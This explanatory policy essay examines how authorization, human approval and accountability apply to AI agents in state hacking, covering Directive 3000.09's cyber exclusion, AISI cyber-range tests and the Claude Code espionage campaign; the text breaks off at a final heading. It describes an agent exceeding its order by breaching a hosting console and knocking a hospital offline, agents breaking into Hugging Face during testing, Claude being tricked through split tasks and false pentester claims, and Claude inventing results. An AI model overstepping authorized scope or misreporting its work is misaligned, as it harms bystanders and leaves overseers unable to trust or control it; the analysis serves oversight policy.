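# AI agents and the rules of human approval and accountability for state hacking

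## How states authorize hacking, and what an AI agent changes

State hacking means a government entering computer systems without the owner's consent, to collect information or disrupt what those systems do. Intelligence agencies, military commands and police forces all do it. Under the government's own law, approval by an official with the power to give it separates state hacking from crime. This authorization sets what the hackers may do, to whom and for how long. Most of the safeguards around state hacking (legal advice, records, protection from prosecution, review by legislators) are tied to the authorization.

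These arrangements took shape when people did the hacking, by hand or with software that they started and steered. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI model connected to tools that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), writing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argue that existing frameworks suit human decision-makers or, at most, narrow automated tools under direct human supervision. Whether this is right depends on what an authorization specifies and how much of an operation an agent can now run by itself.

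### The steps of an operation

A hacking operation usually begins with reconnaissance. The operator, meaning the person who runs the operation or supervises the software that runs it, maps the target's machines, finds out which programs they run and looks for weak points. The operator can then get in by logging in with a stolen password, tricking an employee, or using an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The first machine entered seldom holds what the operator wants, so the operator moves from it to others on the network, usually picking up passwords and administrator rights on the way. The operator then carries out the operation's purpose, which is either collection, such as copying files or messages, or an effect, such as shutting a system down or wiping it.

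Espionage only collects information. In the breach of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, for example, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security-clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. A cyber effects operation disrupts, alters or destroys systems or data. Militaries combine the two. General Joshua Rudd, who leads U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the American mission in Venezuela (Rudd 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

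Spying on a system and damaging it take the same steps until the last one. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can copy it or wipe it, and an owner who discovers the intruder cannot easily tell which was planned. The distinction therefore rests heavily on what the intruder has permission to do. A presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, which lets vetted private firms hack foreign criminal groups, makes the same distinction. It separates "cyber surveillance operations" from cyber effects operations, which it defines as disrupting or destroying a target's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026). The firms need the government's express written approval before any effects operation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

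The line between espionage and operations meant to cause effects is less firm in practice than on paper. An exploit can crash the program it attacks, and copying a lot of data can slow an old server to a halt. An agency that approves espionage therefore accepts some risk of an effect, whether or not it records how much.

### What an authorization fixes

An authorization is official permission for an operation that sets its purpose, targets, methods, limits and duration. It may be a warrant, a military order or a minister's written approval, and some are far more detailed than others. In the United States, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 of August 2018 delegated military authority for offensive operations through the Secretary of Defense, now called the Secretary of War, so that Cyber Command could act faster.

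An invented case shows what an authorization usually contains. A foreign-intelligence agency wants to copy mail from one server. The server belongs to a trading company, which rents space from a hosting provider that also handles a hospital's patient records.

| Field | What it fixes | The mail-server order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The law that gives the power to approve the operation | The state's foreign-intelligence statute, which allows collection abroad under a warrant and allows nothing beyond collection |
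| Purpose | The reason for the operation | To learn whether the company buys missile parts for a government under sanctions |
| Target | The systems, accounts or people that the operator may reach | The company's mail server, at one network address, and the mailboxes of four named employees; the provider's own systems and its other customers, the hospital among them, are off limits |
| Methods | The techniques that the operator may use | One named exploit against the mail software, or passwords that the agency already holds |
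| Effects | The consequences that the official accepts | Copies of messages; no change to, loss of or interruption of any data or service |
| Duration | The start and end of the permission | 30 days from signature, with all access removed by the last day |
| Approving official | The person who decides | The minister in charge of the agency, after a lawyer's advice |
| Responsible operator | The person who runs the operation and reports on it | The named officer who leads the team |

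Three of these fields, the targets, methods and effects, together make up the authorization's scope. The legal basis limits that scope, so the minister in this example cannot approve wiping the server under a statute that allows only collection. If the agency needs more than the 30 days in the duration field, it must go back to the minister. The last two rows divide responsibility between the minister, who answers for the decision, and the officer, who answers for what the team then does with it.

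Some of these limits, such as the network address and the date, are easy to check against a record of the operation. Others take judgment, especially whether a given step still serves the purpose, and the order implicitly leaves that judgment to the officer. Its drafters would not think to tell the officer to ask for approval again if the only way in ran through the hospital.

### Scripted tools and agents

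A scripted tool carries out steps that its author fixed in advance. For the mail server, a script might check the mail software's version, send the approved exploit if the version matches, copy the four mailboxes and log out. If any step fails, it stops and reports the failure. The agency's lawyer can read the script, with technical help if needed, and compare each line with the authorization, so approving the tool is almost the same as approving every act it will perform.

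Much older automation falls between the script and the agent. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which competing programs found software flaws, patched their own and exploited their rivals' without human supervision. But as Dotterrer and colleagues recount, those programs handled only the file formats and classes of flaw that the contest had defined beforehand. A lawyer could not have predicted each move the programs made, but could have described every kind of move open to them.

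An agent starts from a goal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses this property to define its highest level of concern about hacking, which it calls "Critical". A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish "given only a high level desired goal".

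Suppose the agency gives an agent the goal of copying the four mailboxes, and on the third day the company installs an update that closes the flaw. The script would fail and report the failure. A human operator would probably fail too, and then ask the minister for a wider order. The agent instead looks for another way in and finds the hosting provider's management console. It guesses a weak password and uses the console to open the mail server with administrator access. To apply the change, it restarts the shared machine, which takes the hospital's patient records offline for twenty minutes.

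The agent did what its operator wanted. Nothing malfunctioned, and every step served the goal. The operation kept to the purpose in the table but exceeded nearly all of the scope. The console was outside the target field, the password guess was outside the methods, and the outage turned a collection order into something much closer to an effects operation. The agency should have written the exclusions into the agent's instructions. But an instruction to avoid the hospital works only if the agent recognizes the hospital's systems, and on a shared machine it may see only a list of numbered customers.

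### What agents can do so far

The agent in that example needs real skill, and the best public measure of such skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, and must find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes.

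In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps of the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms, so these figures describe attacks on weakly defended systems to which somebody already has access.

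AISI has since made the test much harder with Zero Energy, a range that has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The agents were given one objective, to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of a particular administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools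 to do so.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no security team was there to respond, and one important Windows defense was off for technical reasons. A fault in the range's router also let the agents forge connections that appeared internal, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. These conditions make the result a somewhat weaker measure of skill than the perfect score suggests. But I think the router fault makes it stronger evidence about authorization, because the designers had a clear idea of where an attack would start and the agents started somewhere else.

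Earlier in 2026, Dotterrer and colleagues judged that agents could not sustain coherent multi-stage operations and needed repeated trials to succeed. The December runs make that judgment out of date for networks with no active defenders. Dotterrer and colleagues also had doubts about abilities that no benchmark measured at the time, such as weighing the risk of revealing an agent's tools or sponsor. Zero Energy did not measure these either.

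A 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which its researchers summarize in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, sets a more demanding standard. It reserves the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that can run, from start to finish, campaigns that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The researchers thought such systems might be feasible before the end of the decade. A 15-hour run towards one password hash falls well short of that standard, but in 2025 a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had already run much of a spying campaign through the company's coding agent, Claude Code. For high-risk American operations using systems that meet the full standard, the researchers want executive-level approval and a documented risk assessment. This would raise the rank of the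 approving official in the table above. It would do less for the methods row, because even a president would approve the operation before the agent had chosen its route.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how closely a person controls such a system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop its actions.

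The terms fit single actions better than whole systems. The agency in the example could let its agent scan the mail server freely while an officer watches, but require the officer's approval before every exploit or login. The officer would then see a request to use the provider's console, which the order forbids. If the officer only watched, stopping the agent would depend on noticing in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), far more than a supervisor could follow in real time.

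Rudd told senators in April 2026 that Cyber Command uses AI in collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control, and that many of its pilot projects already affect operations. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" but is testing varying levels of oversight. He also argues that existing military rules already cover the danger to civilians, because planners know about hospitals and schools before they start. That knowledge helps planners avoid a listed hospital, but the agent in the example reached a listed hospital through a machine that no planner had looked at. Test environments don't always contain agents either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,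 during a security evaluation.

When the hospital calls the provider, and the provider traces the restart to a foreign intelligence agency, the minister will have a signed order for four mailboxes and the officer will have an instruction that repeated it. Neither document mentions the console, so it is unclear who approved this act, whether it was within scope, and who is accountable for it.

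## Why the Pentagon's autonomous weapons rules leave out cyber capabilities

The agent that took over the hosting provider's console had an order with limits, but no rule required its makers to build it to stop at those limits. The U.S. Department of Defense has such a rule for weapons. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers armed drones, missiles and other machines that use software to find or attack targets. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Both versions exclude cyber capabilities, so the directive covers an AI agent that chooses which tanks to attack but not one that chooses which computers to attack.

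### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current public rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classify a weapon by who chooses its targets. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses which ones to hit.

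A specific target group might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but under the glossary it cannot be a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a drone after six tanks seen on a certain road has therefore selected the targets. If the operator sends it after any tank of that model in the district, the drone selects them. This distinction can become unclear during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and the definitions do not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

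Both kinds of weapon must allow the people in charge to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The directive does not define this phrase. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the conditions in which a weapon operates. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon whose behavior is well understood.

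The rules also require a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behavior. Operators need a display that shows which actions are theirs and which the system will take, and a clear way to switch functions off.

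Autonomous weapons then face senior review at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. It needs approval again before fielding (operational use), with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

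Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against incoming attacks. Autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" are also exempt. That phrase roughly means acting on equipment without blowing it up, and the 2012 version of the rules gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

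### How the exclusion changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 version does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which is a wider exclusion if read literally. The old wording covered only systems for cyberspace operations, so it plainly included a program that Cyber Command used to break into a network. It fit less well with hacking software that a drone carried to blind a radar before firing a missile. The new wording could cover that software wherever the military installs it, although the missile would still fall under the directive.

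The drafters probably did not mean to widen the cyber exclusion, which the Pentagon presented as unchanged at the time. The 2023 text also added a separate exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which would exempt a harmless network scanner even without the cyber exclusion.

### The reason the Pentagon gave

On the day the new directive took effect, a DefenseScoop reporter asked Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, about the exclusion of cyber systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, he answered that the 2012 directive had already excluded them and that the update did not change this. He added that "a number of different policies" govern how the military develops, deploys and uses cyber systems, and that the department did not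 think a cyber requirement in this directive was necessary "at this time".

His answer explains why the Pentagon kept the exclusion in 2023, but not why it wrote one in 2012. He also named none of the policies. Policies on cyber operations do exist. The Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023) devotes an appendix to cyberspace policies, strategies and guidance. The Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Operations Policy* describes an office whose job includes writing policy on "cyber forces, systems and their employment". Whether those policies serve the same purpose as Directive 3000.09 depends on their contents, and some of the most important policies are classified. One of these is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which delegated authority for offensive operations. From what is publicly known, it concerns who may approve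 an operation, not how developers must build and test the tool.

Two public sets of rules allow a partial check. The department's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, cover its AI capabilities in general, including cyber tools. An Air Force instruction requires "a thorough and accurate legal review" of all offensive cyber actions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The table compares both sets of rules with the directive's main duties.

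| Duty in Directive 3000.09 | Nearest public rule that reaches a cyber agent | What that rule lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | AI principles: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care | Any mention of force or of choosing targets |
| Ending the engagement, or getting operator input, at the commander's limits | AI principles: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | A duty on the system to stop or ask by itself |
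| Realistic testing against adversaries who adapt | AI principles: testing within the system's defined uses | The adversary |
| Technology that personnel can audit | AI principles: auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Very little |
| Legal review | Air Force instruction on cyber capabilities | Force outside the Air Force |
| Senior approval before development and again before fielding | No public equivalent found | The whole duty |

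Classified policies may fill some of these gaps, and Horowitz was in a position to know whether they do, so his claim is credible. But he did not claim that the cyber policies match each of the directive's duties. Judging by the public evidence, they overlap with the directive on auditing and legal review but fall well short on the two duties that matter most for agents: stopping at the limits and getting senior approval for the system itself.

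### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Most of the tools military hackers use are not weapons, but that does not fully explain the cyber exclusion. Password crackers and implants that copy files apply no force, and the directive has only ever applied to weapon systems, so the exclusion makes a difference only for tools that are or might be weapons. American military doctrine describes offensive cyber operations as the application of force in and through cyberspace, and the directive expressly covers force that is neither lethal nor kinetic.

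The argument for the exclusion is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of separating spying tools from weapons. An agent built for spying can usually do damage as well, so if the directive covered every agent with that ability, the Pentagon would have to put its espionage tools through weapons testing. A blanket exclusion avoids this, but so would a rule that applied only when an agent has permission to cause disruption or damage. Authorizations already distinguish that permission from permission to spy.

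Speed is another reason for the exclusion. An exploit can become worthless the day a vendor fixes the flaw, and the senior review takes two rounds of approval by three officials. Because those officials approve a weapon system rather than each use of it, they could approve an agent once and let its operators add new exploits afterwards. The waiver for urgent need would cover emergencies. Replacing the AI model inside the agent is a harder problem. Developers may do this several times a year, and each replacement changes the system's algorithms, which can send a weapon back for review if the changes are substantial. Officials would have to either repeat the review often or accept much larger changes than they do in a missile.

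The Pentagon has good reason to keep cyber tools secret, since a target that learns of an exploit can block it. The working group that prepares senior reviews draws its members from ten offices, so a review could spread the secret widely. But reviewers mostly need to know what an agent may do and how it stops, and they can often learn that without learning which flaw it exploits. The directive also has no exemption for secret aircraft or missiles. The need for secrecy supports limiting review to a small group with the right clearances, but it is a poor reason to have no review. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the unnamed policies are adequate.

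The main argument against the exclusion is that the technology has changed since the Pentagon wrote it in 2012. Officials could then mostly assume that a person or a fixed script had chosen a cyber tool's targets. An agent can now choose its own targets and route, which is the property that makes a weapon autonomous under the directive. It would be odd to require senior approval when a drone has that property but not when software that might shut down a power grid has it.

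Defenders of the exclusion can argue that the directive's vocabulary fits hacking poorly. An "engagement" is a fairly short event in a physical place, whereas a hacking operation can last months and pass through machines in a dozen countries. This argument was stronger in 2012, when the duty to stop or ask a human operator mentioned only time limits. The 2023 text added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", a phrase broad enough to include a list of permitted networks and methods. A separate directive for cyber agents would still probably fit better than an extension of this one. If it contained the duties that the public rules lack, it would answer most of the objection to leaving cyber out.

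### A drone and a server

Suppose an American commander wants to blind an enemy air-defense brigade for two hours, using an AI agent that chooses its own targets. She could send a drone whose agent searches a 20-kilometer square for the brigade's radar trucks and destroys those it finds. Or she could ask Cyber Command to put an agent into the brigade's network to find and disable the servers that carry radar data.

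The drone is an autonomous weapon because "any radar truck in the square" is a type of target, not a specific group. Three senior officials must approve the system before development and three before fielding. Testers must test it against an enemy that uses decoys. If the trucks drive out of the square, the drone must break off or get new input from its operator. If engineers later retrain it to hunt fuel trucks, the new targets may require a new review.

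"Any server that carries radar data" is just as general, so the second agent would be autonomous under the same definition, but because of the exclusion, none of these duties apply to it. Suppose that, an hour in, the agent finds the brigade also sends its data through a server at the civil aviation authority, which uses the data to keep airliners apart. The server matches the agent's instructions. The law of war still protects the airliners' passengers, and the commander's orders and rules of engagement still bind her and her operators. But Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to build the agent to recognize this server as a reason to stop, or to test whether it would.

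If the exclusion were deleted, the server agent would probably still avoid senior review, because weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and here it intends only to cut off radar data. An agent meant to open the gates of a dam would probably not qualify. Even with the exemption, the duties on human judgment, testing and stopping at limits would apply to the server agent. The duty to stop at limits is the one that would also have helped with the hosting provider's console.

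It would help only if the commander had set limits that the software could recognize. A drone can compare its position with a square on a map. An agent would need a similar limit, such as a list of networks it may enter, and would have to ask before entering any machine not on the list. That rule would make it ask about the aviation server. But if a server inside the brigade's own network also fed the aviation authority, the agent would not ask, and the outcome would depend on whether planners had tested for shared systems in advance.

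### Changes in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the new version, which is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

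A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so both can be true. If physical weapons changed in the way the doctrine describes, Directive 3000.09 would apply. It classes a weapon that initiates attacks while a person monitors it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which usually needs senior approval unless it is purely defensive. Where commanders use the same targeting process for cyber operations, the directive would not require similar approval for an agent that initiated them.

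On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gives the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews afterwards. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the cyber exclusion, so the Pentagon may keep or drop it. Horowitz, by then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the update was already expected but its substance was unknown. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wanted Congress to write the revised rules into law once the Pentagon issued them.

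Two other provisions of NSPM-11 could affect cyber agents even if the exclusion stays. One orders a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The other requires every AI technology that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That standard has no exception for cyberspace, but it is weaker than the duty in Directive 3000.09 because the corrective action can come after the harm, as when an operator notices the aviation server going down and restarts it. A classified annex, due on the same schedule, may add more.

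The new directive was due on September 3. In late July, Just Security still treated the update as pending and recommended that it clarify where AI agents fit, since the existing definitions focus on individual weapons. News coverage through early December does not mention a revised directive. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued its work on autonomous weapons. A November 30 memo sets an October 1, 2027, deadline for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission concerns unmanned systems, and the project behind it aims to combine the military's scattered drone programs. It is not known whether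 a revised Directive 3000.09 would still exclude cyber capabilities.

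## Which decisions must stay with human operators

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator when it reaches the commander's limits. A similar duty for hacking agents would do little good unless it specified what an agent should ask about. An agent that asked about everything would work hardly faster than a human operator, but if it asked about nothing, the operator could point only to the original order when something went wrong. A sensible rule has to distinguish between the decisions in an operation, because human judgment matters far more for some than for others.

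### Seven decisions in an operation

In the earlier example, an agency wants four mailboxes from a trading company's mail server. Its minister chose the target for reasons that lay almost entirely outside the network, such as intelligence about missile parts and the diplomatic damage if the agency were caught. An agent inside the network can find the machine with the most mail, but it probably cannot know that an allied service already has an informant in the company. If an agent chose the target, the agency could not properly explain why it hacked this company, and an oversight body would have no official's reasoning to examine.

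Strangers scan public servers all the time, but they may not log in without the owner's consent, so an operation becomes an intrusion when it enters the system. A check just before entry can also catch a mistake before it does harm. Hosting providers reassign network addresses, so the address in a 30-day order may belong to another customer by the third week. An agent can check this too, perhaps more reliably than a tired officer. The greater loss from skipping human approval is that no person decides on the timing, such as whether to break in on the eve of trade talks.

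The order also names one exploit, which the agency's engineers have presumably tested. An exploit that the agent writes during the operation would not have had that testing and could crash the server. Using it also exposes it to the target, who may use it against others. A person should decide whether four mailboxes justify those risks. Exposure matters less than it did when people took months to write a good exploit, since an agent may be able to write another quickly, but the risk of a crash remains.

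Of all the decisions in a spying operation, whether to enter a third party's network is the one a human most needs to make. Entering it puts people at risk who have done nothing to attract the agency's interest. The network may also be in an allied country, or in the agency's own, where stricter rules usually apply. If an AI agent opens a hosting provider's console by itself, nobody weighs the interests of, for example, a hospital that uses the same hardware.

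The agency cannot reverse the harm of taking data, because deleting a copied message does not undo having read it. An agent that looks for anything valuable may well copy other mailboxes too, even though the order names only four employees. Agents could also improve on current practice. Researchers writing in Just Security describe small AI programs that would sort files on the hacked machine and send home only the most useful, instead of copying everything. That could spare many bystanders' messages, provided that a person decides what counts as useful.

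Shutting down or wiping a system requires judging whether the result justifies the harm. In war, the legal test of proportionality requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that this law relies on human reason, but they also cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes comply with its spirit without a human in the loop and might avoid errors that people make under stress. Even if an agent estimated the harm better than an officer could, a government would still have to decide whether to accept it. A rival state may also treat the effect as an armed attack, and accountable officials should decide whether to take that risk.

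By contrast, an agent should always be free to stop, and a person should always be able to make it stop. The researchers in Just Security think that the power to pause, redirect or abort partly explains why decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. If the agent alone decides when it has finished, it could carry on after the operation's purpose has disappeared, for example after a ceasefire. Stopping can also do damage if it leaves a server halfway through a change, so engineers have to design a safe way to halt.

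### Whether an approval covers what an agent does

The case for reserving any of these decisions rests on an argument about permission:

1. An approval covers an act that somebody described to the approving official.
2. An AI agent chooses its acts after the approval.
3. People cannot check each choice before the agent carries it out.
4. So the approval does not cover what the agent does.

Under the ordinary idea of consent, approval covers only what was described to the person giving it. A minister who signs for one exploit against one server has not permitted a password guess against the provider's console, even if he would have agreed had the officer asked. Agents, almost by definition, make choices after approval. Whether a person can check those choices depends on how fast the agent acts. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that the commander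 "owns the consequence but never owned the decision" when a system acts by default and finishes before a person can intervene. He argues that such a system has in practice acted without authority.

Authorizations have always covered classes of action. A judge who signs a search warrant for a house does not approve the opening of each drawer. Similarly, the minister's order allows the use of "passwords that the agency already holds", which may be hundreds, and leaves the officer to choose among them. Nobody checks each of the officer's keystrokes. If every action needed its own approval, most human hacking would be unauthorized too.

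Military doctrine includes this kind of delegation. Under mission command, a commander states the intent of an operation and subordinates choose how to achieve it, even when they cannot reach the commander. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, argues that the Pentagon should treat agents the same way. He considers them closer to subordinates than to tools because they can act on intent when cut off from command.

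This objection defeats the simple form of the argument. An approval can cover a class of acts, so an agent's choices don't fall outside the approval just because it makes them later. The important questions are whether the description of the class settles the case, and whether whoever is choosing can tell when it does not. In judging this, human subordinates rely on more than their orders. They know a good deal about what their superiors would refuse, and they have reason to fear the consequences of guessing wrong.

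AI agents have less judgment than human operators and less fear of consequences. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, compares them with 19-year-old Marine corporals, whom Americans trust with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to recognize what they probably shouldn't do. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports his view that current public AI lacks that knowledge. Better models may narrow this difference, but they would not fear consequences. Nichols concedes that an agent "has no career to end" and in law no guilty mind, so the commander who fields it must bear all the responsibility.

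The minister's approval covers the agent's choices only where the order clearly settles them, such as which folder of a listed mailbox to read first, and not choices the order leaves unsettled or excludes, such as opening the console. No drafter can list every unsettled case in advance, so an authorization keeps its meaning only if the agent stops when it reaches a choice the order doesn't settle and a person decides. Such choices are most likely to involve a new exploit, a third party's network or an unplanned effect.

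### Where people decided in the Claude Code campaign

The best-known real operation of this kind is the spying campaign run through Claude Code, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to mid-September 2025 and describes about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

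The attackers used mostly open-source security tools and wrote software that split each attack into small tasks, which separate copies of Claude carried out. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic estimates, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

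People kept a few decisions. Set against the seven decisions above, the division of work looked roughly like this.

| Decision | Who made it, in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People named the organizations; Claude identified the valuable systems inside them |
| Entering | People approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation |
| Using a new exploit | Claude wrote and tested the exploit; people approved its use to get in |
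| Moving into a third party's network | Anthropic describes no such step |
| Taking data | Claude searched, extracted and sorted the data; people approved the final selection |
| Causing an effect | Anthropic reports no disruption, but Claude created a hidden user account on a victim's system |
| Stopping | Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days; it mentions no decision by the attackers to stop |

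In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In an example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The order of events matters more than the ratio of working times. In the break-in, Claude confirmed that its exploit worked by making the victim's server send a signal back. It did this before anyone approved exploitation, so it had almost certainly already run some version of the attack on the live target. In the data theft, Claude created a hidden account and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the reviewer approved what to take. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before the approval.

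Late approval is only a minor irregularity for spies who don't mind breaking the victim's law, but it would put an agency acting under the minister's order in breach. The order allows no change to the server, and a hidden account is a change. An official who wants to reserve the decision to enter therefore has to define entry to include testing the exploit.

Anthropic is also unclear about how much the human operators decided inside a victim's network. In one passage, they authorized the use of stolen credentials to move between machines. In another, they only reviewed the credentials and approved access to especially sensitive systems, while Claude tried the credentials across internal services by itself.

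Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the attackers had to check every claim. These errors also weaken the approvals, because the reviewers were reading findings and recommendations that Claude had written.

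Several security specialists doubted the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for an intruder. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for its disclosure but shared some of the concern about transparency. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubts that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else can.

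These criticisms mainly concern how autonomous the attack was and whether outsiders can check that. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, not any planning, argument or refusal that the attackers handled among themselves, so the human share of the decisions may have been larger than its estimate suggests. The 80 to 90 percent figure is best read as one company's estimate of tactical work. The criticisms cast less doubt on whether such a campaign is possible. Murray argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders would be foolish to assume that weak AI hacking will stay weak, and AISI's tests in 2026 support his view.

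### What it costs to ask a person

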